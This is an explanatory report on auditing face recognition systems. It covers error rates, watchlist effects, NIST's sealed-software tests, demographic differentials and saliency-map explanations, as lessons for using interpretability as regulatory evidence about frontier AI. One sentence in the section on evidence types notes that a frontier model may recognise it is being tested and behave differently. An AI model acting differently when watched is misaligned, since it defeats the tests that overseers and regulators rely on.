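# What audits of biometric systems show about using interpretability as regulatory evidence

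## How face recognition works and what an audit can examine

Face recognition systems automatically compare images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Face recognition is a branch of biometrics, which recognises people by bodily traits such as the face, fingerprints or iris. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search photographs and live video for people they want to find. Governments have bought these systems for years, during which laboratories have measured their errors, courts have heard challenges to their use, and certifiers have examined some of them.

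Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as the systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. An auditor can test the system from outside, by feeding in faces and counting mistakes, or can ask to see its code, parameters and training data. Interpretability research adds explanations of why a system gave a particular output, which researchers derive from a model's internal workings or from its responses to altered inputs. Such material can serve as regulatory evidence if a regulator, court, buyer or certifier can rely on it, and others can check it, when deciding whether a system meets a requirement. Regulators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now have to decide how far it can serve that purpose. Public bodies have already had to make that decision about face recognition many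 times.

### From a photograph to a score

Most current systems follow the same sequence, for which *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives figures. A surveillance image begins as about two million pixel values. A detector finds a face in it and marks five landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software uses these landmarks to rotate and scale the face into a standard position, then crops the image to a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total). A neural network converts that square into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, or template. The software then compares two embeddings and produces one number, the similarity score.

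Face recognition depends mostly on the embedding, a list of 512 numbers that the network produces from a photograph. Developers train the network on photographs of known people, adjusting its parameters until photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers, so an auditor learns very little from reading an embedding directly.

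A common way to compare two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity, which *City Sentinel* (2026), the description of a surveillance system, writes as

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *City Sentinel* reports a match when S exceeds 0.35, a threshold its developers adjusted by experiment. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses the same kind of network and the same formula with a threshold of 0.72. Its developers chose that figure to balance precision (93% of reported matches were right) against recall (it found 81% of true matches) on 200 test pairs. Two hundred pairs are far too few to establish a very low error rate, because even a test with no mistakes in 200 comparisons of different people could not rule out a true error rate above 1%.

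A face recognition score can be interpreted only on the scale of the algorithm that produced it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US government's face recognition tests. Its slides *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) give several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because different people score that high on those algorithms less than once in two million comparisons. An NEC algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it failed to match the photographs because different people score that high on the NEC algorithm about once in 500 comparisons.

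### Verification and search

In one-to-one verification, the software compares two images and accepts or rejects the pair. A passport gate, for example, compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph in the passport. In one-to-many search, or identification, the software compares a single image, the probe, with every image in a stored set. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as applying a threshold to a pair's similarity score, and identification as ranking the whole stored set by similarity to the probe.

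The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes two settings for a search, the number of top matches to return and the threshold they must reach. Police use these settings in different ways. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of three uses, done for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Live recognition compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist, the set of reference images being searched, and raises an alert when a score passes the threshold. In retrospective search, a detective submits a still image after the event, and in operator-initiated search, an officer photographs somebody with a mobile device. Both return a short list of candidates.

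The retrospective searches in Mansfield's test used no threshold. For people who were in the database of about 178,000 images, they ranked the right person first every time. When the person is absent, a search without a threshold still returns candidates, so Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation as 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends on the human reviewer who checks the list.

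### Error rates and the threshold

For one-to-one comparison there are two basic error rates, both defined at a given threshold T:

- False match rate (FMR): the number of comparisons between different people that score T or more, divided by all comparisons between different people.
- False non-match rate (FNMR): the number of comparisons between two images of one person that score below T, divided by all such comparisons.

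Testers set the threshold T from the false match rate. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* explains that they compare many images of different people, look at the distribution of the scores, and choose the score that only the desired share of comparisons exceeds. The algorithm and the photographs then determine the FNMR. NIST (2019) notes that raising the threshold far enough brings false matches to zero and misses to 100%. The system's owner chooses how high to set it, and Grother's slides describe the threshold as the owner's means of implementing a policy.

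Searches are measured differently because each one involves many comparisons. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is how often a search for someone on the list returns the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for someone not on the list returns anyone. To measure TPIR in the street, a police force has to send people it knows past the cameras, because otherwise it can't tell whom the system missed.

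The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives measured figures for the trade-off. The laboratory replayed street video of 401 recruited people walking past police cameras, about 4,000 times in total, and compared their faces with roughly 180,000 custody images.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts in the test | Expected FPIR, list of 18,000 | Expected FPIR, list of 1,800 |
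|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alerts, but the system then missed roughly another eleven of every hundred listed people who walked by. The laboratory calculated the figures in the last two columns by dividing the rate it had measured on the large list by ten and by a hundred. The rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts, which came from three people.

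### How the watchlist multiplies errors

The laboratory's division relies on a simple model. Suppose a search amounts to N separate comparisons, one for each image on the list. The search avoids a false positive only if every one of those comparisons does, so, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives it,

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small.

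If the FMR is one in a million and the watchlist has 18,000 people, multiplying the two gives 0.018, and the full formula gives an FPIR of about 1.8%. With a watchlist of 1,800, the FPIR is about 0.18%. If 100,000 people who are not on the list walk past the camera, the longer list produces about 1,780 false alerts and the shorter one about 180.

Apple claims a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID, where a stranger's face is compared with a single enrolled face. That rate would be a poor setting for face recognition in a street. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, and both lists in the example exceed it. To meet the guideline with 18,000 images, the FMR has to fall to about one in 18 million. The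 Corsight result at threshold 55 implies an even lower rate, around one in a hundred million per comparison if the model holds.

In the model, expected false alerts equal the number of passers-by times the length of the watchlist times the FMR, so doubling either the crowd or the watchlist doubles them. This does not support the College's further advice that the number of people passing the camera greatly affects the number of false alerts and that the size of the watchlist has a smaller effect.

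However, NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons, and some adjust their scores so that FPIR stays roughly constant as the list grows. With that adjustment, FPIR would be about the same on a shorter list, so dividing a measured rate by a hundred would badly understate the false alerts.

The FMR also varies between groups. Grother gives an example with two groups whose members never match members of the other group. The list holds 20,000 people from a group with an FMR of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an FMR of one in ten million. Using the approximate formula, a search for an unlisted member of the smaller group has a 20% chance of a false positive, against 0.8% for the larger. A thousand such searches from each group would produce about 200 false positives for the smaller group and 8 for the larger, so the average rate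 of about 10% describes neither. Such a gap in error rates between groups is called a demographic differential. Its effect in use depends on the algorithm, who is on the list and whom the operator searches for.

A system with a low FPIR can also produce mostly false alerts. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, counted 2,825 false matches among 3,140 alerts in earlier use by South Wales Police, or 90%. That figure is a share of all alerts, whereas FPIR is the share of unlisted people scanned who trigger a false alert. Suppose 20 people on a list of 18,000 walk by among 100,000 unlisted people. At the Corsight rates for threshold 55, the police would get about 18 correct alerts and about 18 false ones. At an FMR of one in a million and the same TPIR, 99% of the alerts would be false. Both measures are valid, but a buyer or a court needs to know which one is being reported.

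### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor of a face recognition system can gather four kinds of evidence. They differ in the questions they can answer.

| Evidence | Example | How often does it fail? | For whom? | Why? | Will it fail elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome tests | Replaying street video against a watchlist and counting alerts | Yes | Yes, with enough people in each group | Hints only | Only for conditions like those of the test |
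| Internal analysis | Counting the groups in the training images; reading the search code | No | Suggests where to look | In part | Gives grounds for a prediction, which needs a test |
| Explanations of single decisions | A saliency map, which marks the parts of a face that raised a score | No | No | For one match, if the explanation is accurate | No |
| Documents on building and management | Design records, threshold policy, risk assessment | Only by reporting somebody's test | Likewise | Why people made a choice | Shows whether version and settings match those tested |

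Cen and Alur argue that auditors must, at a minimum, be able to submit inputs of their choice to the finished model and observe the outputs. They argue that other materials are not enough to establish how the model behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and other choices, and so can the same training procedure. They compare outcome testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. They concede that outcome testing cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

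Their further claim, that such tests are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, holds only if the test images resemble those in use. Grother's slides show very small, low-resolution faces producing high scores between different people, and a face turned away from the camera raising both kinds of error. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* criticises benchmarks for using clear, static photographs when surveillance footage is often degraded. The College of Policing treats NIST's results as a starting point and advises forces to measure their own algorithm on operationally realistic data. A face matcher ordinarily gives the same score to the same two images whoever submits them, but a frontier model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently.

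Internal analysis can add the most to questions about causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting or a badly angled camera can raise missed matches for one group. False matches vary between groups even in good photographs, when an algorithm's scores are higher for one group than for another, and NIST names under-representation in the training images as a possible cause. An outcome test can show the difference in scores. Counting the training images can show whether the group is under-represented, which would make that cause plausible, but proving it would require retraining the network on more faces from that group and measuring again. An auditor could read the search code to learn whether false alerts should increase with the size of the watchlist, but an auditor who can run outcome tests on watchlists of different lengths may not need the code.

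Some explanations of a single decision use no evidence from inside the model. An analyst can cover parts of a photograph, run the comparison again and map how the score changes. Whether or not a map is made using the model's internals, someone still has to check that the regions it marks actually drove the score.

Documents matter partly because software changes. Mansfield reports a true positive identification rate of 89% for the version of NEC's NeoFace that he tested, with a false positive identification rate of about one in 6,000 on a list of 10,000. Earlier versions had rates of about 72% and one in 1,000, on shorter lists. A police force with a good test report therefore also needs a record of the version and threshold it uses.

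Four questions apply to each case below. Who asked for internal evidence? Did they receive the code, the training data, a summary, or a refusal? Could anyone outside the developer check the evidence by repeating the analysis or testing a prediction drawn from it? Did the evidence lead a buyer, judge or regulator to do something they would not have done based on the outcome tests and documents alone?

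## The US government's face recognition tests

NIST has measured the errors of hundreds of face recognition algorithms without asking developers how their software works. It called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when it split the programme in two, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers verification and search. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other analysis of face images, such as estimating age or finding defects in a photograph. According to NIST, the procedures for taking part did not change.

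### How the tests run

A developer starts with a programming interface that NIST publishes, such as *FRVT Ongoing 1:1* for verification. The interface specifies how NIST's test program calls the developer's software, so every entry must accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output. The developer adapts its software to the interface, runs it through a validation package that NIST supplies, and compiles it into a library, a file that a computer can execute but a person cannot easily read. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, in its 2021 version for the search tests, requires the developer to send executable code, validation results, configuration files and documentation. The developer encrypts and signs the submission before sending it.

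NIST runs the library on its own computers, using photographs that it does not share with developers. A developer may submit to each track once every four calendar months, according to NIST's programme page. This limit makes it harder to tune an algorithm to the hidden photographs by submitting successive variants and comparing the results.

The agreement rules out anonymous entries. Until NIST receives its software, a developer can withdraw without any public record, but after the test NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name. A developer therefore cannot enter and then suppress a poor result, although it can test many versions privately and submit the best.

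NIST publishes error rates and rankings without a pass mark, but it sets a minimum accuracy for entry to the search track. NIST (2019) already required developers to show high accuracy in verification before they could enter, and Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported a new minimum for new participants in October 2026. Meeting the minimum qualifies an algorithm for testing but does not mean NIST has judged it accurate enough for a border gate or a police search.

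The procedure does not require developers to hand over source code or training photographs. NIST (2020), a report on search algorithms, cites the compiled format as its reason for not describing how the algorithms work. The package must contain the network's parameters for the software to run. But NIST promises in the agreement to use a submission only for the agreed test and to keep it from third parties unless the developer consents in writing. NIST staff would therefore need the developer's permission to study a network's internals, even though they have the file.

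### The 2019 study of demographic differentials

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how the errors of 189 algorithms from 99 developers varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. The researchers used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and border pictures of travellers. The first three collections mostly meet photographic standards, but the border pictures do not because officers have little time to take them. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other collections the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries that have had relatively little long-distance immigration.

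For the main experiment on false matches, the team used 126 verification algorithms to compare 442,019 application photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, which made about 195 billion pairs. It had already set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, on a separate set of 93 million comparisons between mugshots of different people. It then kept that threshold and measured the FMR for each group.

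Holding the threshold constant matters because real systems nearly always apply one threshold to everybody. According to the authors, most academic studies instead compared groups' false non-match rates at the same false match rate. That requires a separate threshold for each group, which removes any difference in false match rates by construction.

The FMR also depends on which people are paired. Testers had traditionally estimated it from random pairs, who often differ in sex, age and origin and so are easy to tell apart. An impostor choosing a stolen passport would pick one belonging to somebody similar. When the team compared only people of the same sex, age group and country, the FMR rose more than tenfold within each country for the algorithm it used as an illustration. A threshold that gives a low FMR on random pairs can therefore give a much higher one for plausible impostors.

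The study's main result was that false positives differed between groups far more than false negatives did.

| Groups compared | False positives in verification | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Race or region of birth | Often 10 to more than 100 times higher in the worst group | Usually differ by a factor below 3; the order of the groups depends on the photographs |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher in women, for most algorithms | Often higher in women, with many exceptions |
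| Age | Higher in children and the elderly | Often higher in younger people, with many exceptions |

In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. For one group of algorithms, the thresholds gave a false match rate of 0.00003 for white men in the mugshots. In the application photographs, the rate was about 0.00012 for Eastern European women, four times as high, and about 0.003 for West African women, 25 times as high again. The total increase is a factor of 100, from one false match in roughly 33,000 comparisons to one in 330. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

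False negatives were more closely tied to the quality of the photographs. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates and Asian and American Indian people the highest. In the hurried border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The authors warn that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race. Ageing strongly affects false negatives, and some groups may have had longer gaps between their photographs.

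The search results come from a narrower set of data, a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots, according to NIST's announcement of the study. False positives were more frequent for African American women. But the researchers detected no false positive differential in search algorithms from some developers, including the French company Idemia, and some of these algorithms were also among the most accurate. The researchers did not say which differentials were too large for use, and they noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a differential was tolerable in any biometric application.

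### Inferring causes from error rates

Grother and colleagues state that they did not try to explain the technical reasons for their results. They did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because they would have needed another algorithm to estimate skin tone from the photographs, and that algorithm might also have performed differently across demographic groups. They also did not fit statistical models to separate the effect of a person's age or sex from that of a picture's brightness or blur, though they considered such models useful. Each face recognition algorithm would have needed its own model, because developers build and train the algorithms independently.

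Error rates alone can still rule out some explanations. Almost every algorithm produced its highest false match rate on Somali faces. The researchers suspected that some people appeared in the records under two identities, but the rate was also high when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians, and one person is unlikely to be recorded under both nationalities. They also rejected a shortage of data, since the figure for Somali men came from 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 people. Most Somali women in the photographs wore headdress that covered their hair and ears, which might make different women look alike to an algorithm. But the men almost never wore any and their rate was high too, so the researchers were left with a well-established effect that they could not explain.

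The tests revealed more about errors on East Asian faces. Most algorithms had a high false match rate for people from East Asia, but several from Chinese developers, including Yitu, Megvii and Dahua, did not. One such algorithm is enough to prove that high error rates for East Asian faces are not inevitable, and an outcome test can establish this without access to the software.

NIST's tests don't show why those algorithms did better. An obvious hypothesis is that Chinese companies train on more Chinese faces, and that this lowers their algorithms' error rates. In NIST's announcement, Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called the results an encouraging sign that "more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but repeated that the study had not examined cause and effect. NIST had measured neither the training sets nor the effect of changing them.

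Some of the study's results do not fit the hypothesis well. Algorithms from the Chinese developers Sensetime, Deepglint and Alphaface had the usual high FMR for East Asian faces, so being developed in China was not enough to lower it. Two algorithms that NIST understood to come from developers in India and Bangladesh showed no advantage on South Asian faces. Yitu's algorithm also had smaller differentials for West Africans, which a large collection of Chinese faces would not obviously explain. These companies' training sets may not have reflected their home populations, or Yitu's network design or the size of its training set may have mattered more, but error rates cannot show which explanation is right.

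The study's only fact about training data comes from Yitu, which reported at a meeting in London in October 2017 that its training set included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Grother and colleagues say they do not know whether this was the whole set. The agreement gave NIST no right to ask for the images, so NIST could not count the faces in Yitu's set or compare them with those in Sensetime's.

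Idemia went further than Yitu and publicly described how it had removed the differential from its search algorithm. NIST's measurements confirmed that the differential was undetectable, but not that this method was the reason. Confirming that would have required running the software with and without the method.

### Results since 2019

The 2019 figures describe algorithms that developers have since replaced many times, and accuracy was already changing quickly before then. NIST found that 0.2% of searches in 2018 failed to return the matching face from the database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. By March 2025, an algorithm from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that this result placed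 eleventh. The tests used different photographs over the years, so the fall in the miss rate from 5% to 0.07% is a rough comparison. Keyless's figure comes from searches without a threshold, so it doesn't measure false positives.

NIST paused the tests in August 2025 to upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, and later resumed them. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that in February 2026 an algorithm QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several search categories. The differences between developers then narrowed, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026). Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*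 (2026) reported that in September a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, entered the search rankings near the top.

Demographic differentials have persisted despite these improvements. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) found that the leading verification algorithms had changed but the disparities remained. The size of the disparities depends on the algorithm, so anyone who wants a current figure has to look up the particular algorithm in NIST's tables instead of quoting the factor of 100 from 2019.

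NIST's table of false positives for verification, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares only people of the same sex, age band and region, which excludes random pairs that are easy to tell apart. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, as in 2019. The table lists the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and ratios for women against men, for people over 65 against those aged 20 to 35, and for East Africa, East Asia and South Asia against Eastern Europe.

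The ratio of worst to best depends on only two of the 50 groups, so the table also has a measure that uses all of them. If FMRᵢ is the rate for group i, n is the number of groups and G is the geometric mean of their rates, the measure is

spread = (1/n) × Σ |log₁₀(FMRᵢ / G)|

A spread of 0 means that all groups have the same rate, and a spread of 1 means that groups typically differ from the mean by a factor of ten. For example, if two groups have rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, G is one in 10,000 and the spread is 1.

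A second table shows false negatives by region of birth. These come from comparing airport immigration pictures with good reference portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. The results in both tables may not apply to search, because some search algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons. NIST measures those algorithms separately and maintains a demographics leaderboard for them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, explains that leaderboard.

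The tables follow from a change that Grother and colleagues announced in 2019. NIST had been giving developers demographic results for verification since 2017, hoping developers would reduce the differentials. But the developers' main incentive in the tests was to lower false negatives overall, so NIST planned to report results in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates. A published ratio gives a company a reason to improve, especially if buyers read it, but it does not prevent a company with a poor ratio from selling its software.

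### Why testing sealed software worked

NIST could compare algorithms because each one processed the same photographs under the same rules. It set each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate (FMR), then compared how many people each one missed. NIST could not have compared developers' own figures this way, because each developer would have chosen its own photographs and thresholds.

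Developers also didn't have to hand over their source code or training data, and NIST agreed to protect their compiled software as proprietary information. By February 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 search algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Many of those companies compete with one another, and some would probably have stayed away if they had had to disclose how they trained their networks. They had a commercial reason to take part, too. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement.

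Even with full cooperation, internal analysis would have been difficult at this scale. The same test program can run hundreds of libraries, but an analyst who wanted to know how the networks represented faces would have had to study each one separately. NIST also did not need to know anything about a developer's methods or reputation, so a company as obscure as TrueSight could rank near the top within weeks of its debut.

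Because the photographs are sealed, outsiders cannot repeat NIST's measurements and have to trust it to run the tests properly. They can still look for the same pattern in other data. Grother and colleagues cite a study by the Florida Institute of Technology and collaborators, which applied four algorithms to mugshots of about 10,000 African Americans and 2,800 white Americans. It also found roughly ten times as many false positives among the African Americans, along with fewer false negatives. A study at the University of Texas at Dallas found a difference of similar size between Asian and white volunteers. These results support NIST's general finding, but they do not verify the figures for any one commercial algorithm.

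### From the tested algorithm to the system in use

A NIST result applies to the software library that the developer submitted. The agreement does not require the library to be commercially available or in use anywhere, and NIST states that it does not test the finished products that contain the algorithms. A company could submit a version that is too slow or too expensive to sell, or submit its ordinary product and then change it. The British police results for successive versions of NEC's software show how much an update can change the results.

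Companies use NIST's test results to sell products. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its position in the August 2026 search results under a headline about its "leadership in trusted biometrics", and Corsight has used NIST figures to sell to British police. NIST's agreement requires a company that uses its results to state that they are not an endorsement and to give the test website's address. It does not require the company to name the product version that contains the tested algorithm, though some do. According to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*, the American developer Rank One stated in 2020 that NIST had tested the algorithm in version 1.22 of its software kit. A buyer can check that it has received the version named in such a statement, but it still relies on the developer's word that this version contains the code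 NIST tested.

Even the same version of an algorithm can perform differently once an operator has installed it. In the 2019 study, NIST set thresholds on mugshots and applied them to application portraits. For algorithms from Sensetime, Panasonic and one other developer, the FMR rose well above the target for nearly all groups. Both collections were well-lit portraits, so a threshold could fail to carry over even between two kinds of good photograph. An operator who applies a threshold from NIST's results to street video has even less reason to expect the published FMR.

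Grother and colleagues also describe an experiment at a US Department of Homeland Security test facility in which different cameras produced markedly different images of the same volunteers. They note that equipment can disadvantage a group. For example, a camera with too narrow a field of view may cut off the top of a tall person's head. Their study included no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. Like the College of Policing, they advise system owners to test on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory.

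Participation is also voluntary. Amazon did not submit Rekognition, a cloud service that it was selling to American police, for the 2019 study, and said that the service's design did not suit NIST's test. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested Rekognition through its public interface and found that it misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex from one photograph is a different task from recognising a face, and NIST draws the same distinction. But the public still had no NIST measurement of how often Rekognition confused two people, and NIST had no power to demand one. Rank One complained in 2020 that several prominent vendors had not submitted verification algorithms for three years or more, and advised buyers to avoid them. Rank One competes with those vendors, but a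 buyer might still reasonably have asked them why they had not submitted any.

An operator who finds a large demographic differential but doesn't know its cause has fewer ways to fix it. The operator alone can raise the threshold, which reduces false matches whatever their cause but increases misses. Grother and colleagues also list more diverse training data and finding features that better separate similar faces as possible remedies. Only the developer can carry those out, and choosing between them depends on knowing whether the network was trained on too few faces from the group or relied on the wrong features. NIST can measure afterwards whether the new version is better.

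## Explanations of face matches and of image quality

NIST's tests don't show why an algorithm matched or missed a particular pair of photographs. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation that could: saliency maps, usually drawn as heat maps over a face, and quality reports, which name defects in the photograph, such as blur, poor lighting or a turned head. Anyone who relies on either needs a way to check whether it is correct, and the named defects are much easier to check.

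### Making a map by covering parts of a face

Some methods for making saliency maps trace the score back through the layers of the network, which requires access to its parameters. Occlusion methods, which cover parts of the photograph and compare the scores, also work on sealed software. XAIface, a European research project on explainable face recognition, developed an occlusion method named S-RISE. As Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues describe it in *Explainability Protocol and Methods (v2)* (2023), it explains the score for photographs A and B in five steps:

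1. The program generates a random mask, which hides some parts of a photograph and leaves the rest visible.
2. It applies the mask to A and leaves B alone.
3. It runs both through the network and computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
4. It repeats this with many different masks.
5. It averages the masks, weighting each by the similarity score it produced.

In the simplest case, Mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it hides it. If sᵢ is the score with that mask and N is the number of masks, the value of the map at p is

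map(p) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ Mᵢ(p)

Suppose the masks leave each pixel visible half the time, and the score averages 0.6 when the bridge of the nose is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden. The bridge of the nose then gets a value of 0.30. A patch of background that has no effect on the score, which averages 0.5 whether the patch is visible or hidden, still gets 0.25, so only the difference between the two values is informative.

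*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) introduced CorrRISE, a method that avoids this problem. For each pixel, it correlates the pixel's visibility with the score across all the masks, so the irrelevant background gets a value near zero. A negative value means that covering the pixel tended to raise the score, and these pixels appear in a separate map of dissimilar regions. CorrRISE masks only one photograph at a time, because a network can match two unrelated people if both faces have squares over them.

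Explaining one face comparison by occlusion, which means masking parts of the image, takes hundreds or thousands of further comparisons. CorrRISE used 500 masks by default in 2023 and 1,000 in 2024. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that another occlusion method, xFace, needs 2,260 passes through the network to produce a single map.

### Deletion and insertion tests

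According to Lu and colleagues, developers of earlier methods for explaining face matches had judged their maps by eye. Deletion and insertion tests score the maps numerically instead. In a deletion test, the tester removes the pixels the map ranks as most important, a few at a time, and measures how quickly recognition fails. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. If the map correctly identifies the pixels the network depends on, removing a few of them should break the match and adding a few should restore it.

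Galdi and colleagues counted how many pixels they had to change before the network reversed its decision. They had to remove 45% of the image with maps made from only 10 masks and 21% with maps made from 500. Using 1,000 masks brought no further improvement. The share they had to add to a blank image fell from 36% with 10 masks to 14% with 1,000. A map made from few masks therefore depends mostly on where the masks happened to fall.

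A later comparison, in Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi's *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024), applied the tests to whole collections of photographs. The researchers removed a growing share of pixels from every image, measured verification accuracy at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. These are their percentages for LFW, a public collection of face photographs:

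| Method | Uses the network's gradients | Similar regions: deletion (lower is better) | Similar regions: insertion (higher is better) | Dissimilar regions: deletion | Dissimilar regions: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 50.00 | 68.90 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RISE | No | 34.46 | 82.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| xSSAB | Yes | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| FGGB | Yes | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
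| xFace | No | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| CorrRISE | No | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |

CorrRISE ranked first at explaining why two photographs matched and last at explaining why two did not. A buyer who saw only the results for matches would overestimate how well it explains a rejection.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested a newer method that uses the network's gradients to alter a photograph until the similarity falls, then marks the pixels that changed most. FAME scored best or close to best in most of their tests, though the margins were often small. When their deepest network compared frontal faces with profiles, FAME scored 55.82 on deletion and 96.24 on insertion, against 56.31 and 96.07 for CorrRISE. For one set of neutral portraits, four of the five methods had the same deletion score, so the deletion test could not rank those four.

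The scores also depend on how the tester removes a pixel. Black squares add sharp edges that a network may treat as features, while blurring may leave enough information for a modern network to use. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that the size of the removed pieces affects the result. It also cites an experiment in which several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking after researchers removed the supposedly important features and retrained the models. CorrRISE's standard mask has ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels, which can hide up to 9,000 of the 12,544 pixels in a face image. The network's training data may not have included such images, and its score may fall partly for that reason. Deletion tests have the same weakness, so a good result for an occlusion method on such a test partly shows that two kinds of masking agree. Zhang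 and Günther acknowledge that no metric for visual explanations is generally accepted.

### Why a convincing map can be wrong

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others, and notes that looking at a map cannot establish this. A program that highlighted the centre of every face would produce plausible maps without using the network. Lu and colleagues checked for this by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers, and CorrRISE then produced meaningless maps. The check rules out methods that ignore the network, but a method can pass it and still mark the wrong regions when the network is properly trained.

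Different methods also attribute the same match to different features. In one search that Lu and colleagues illustrate, CorrRISE and xFace attributed the top result to the nose and beard, xSSAB to the eyebrows, and FGGB to the nose. The researchers concede that it is hard to tell by looking which is right. Human intuition is a poor guide here because people do not know which features they themselves use to recognise a face, as two NIST researchers, Phillips and Przybocki (2020), point out in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*.

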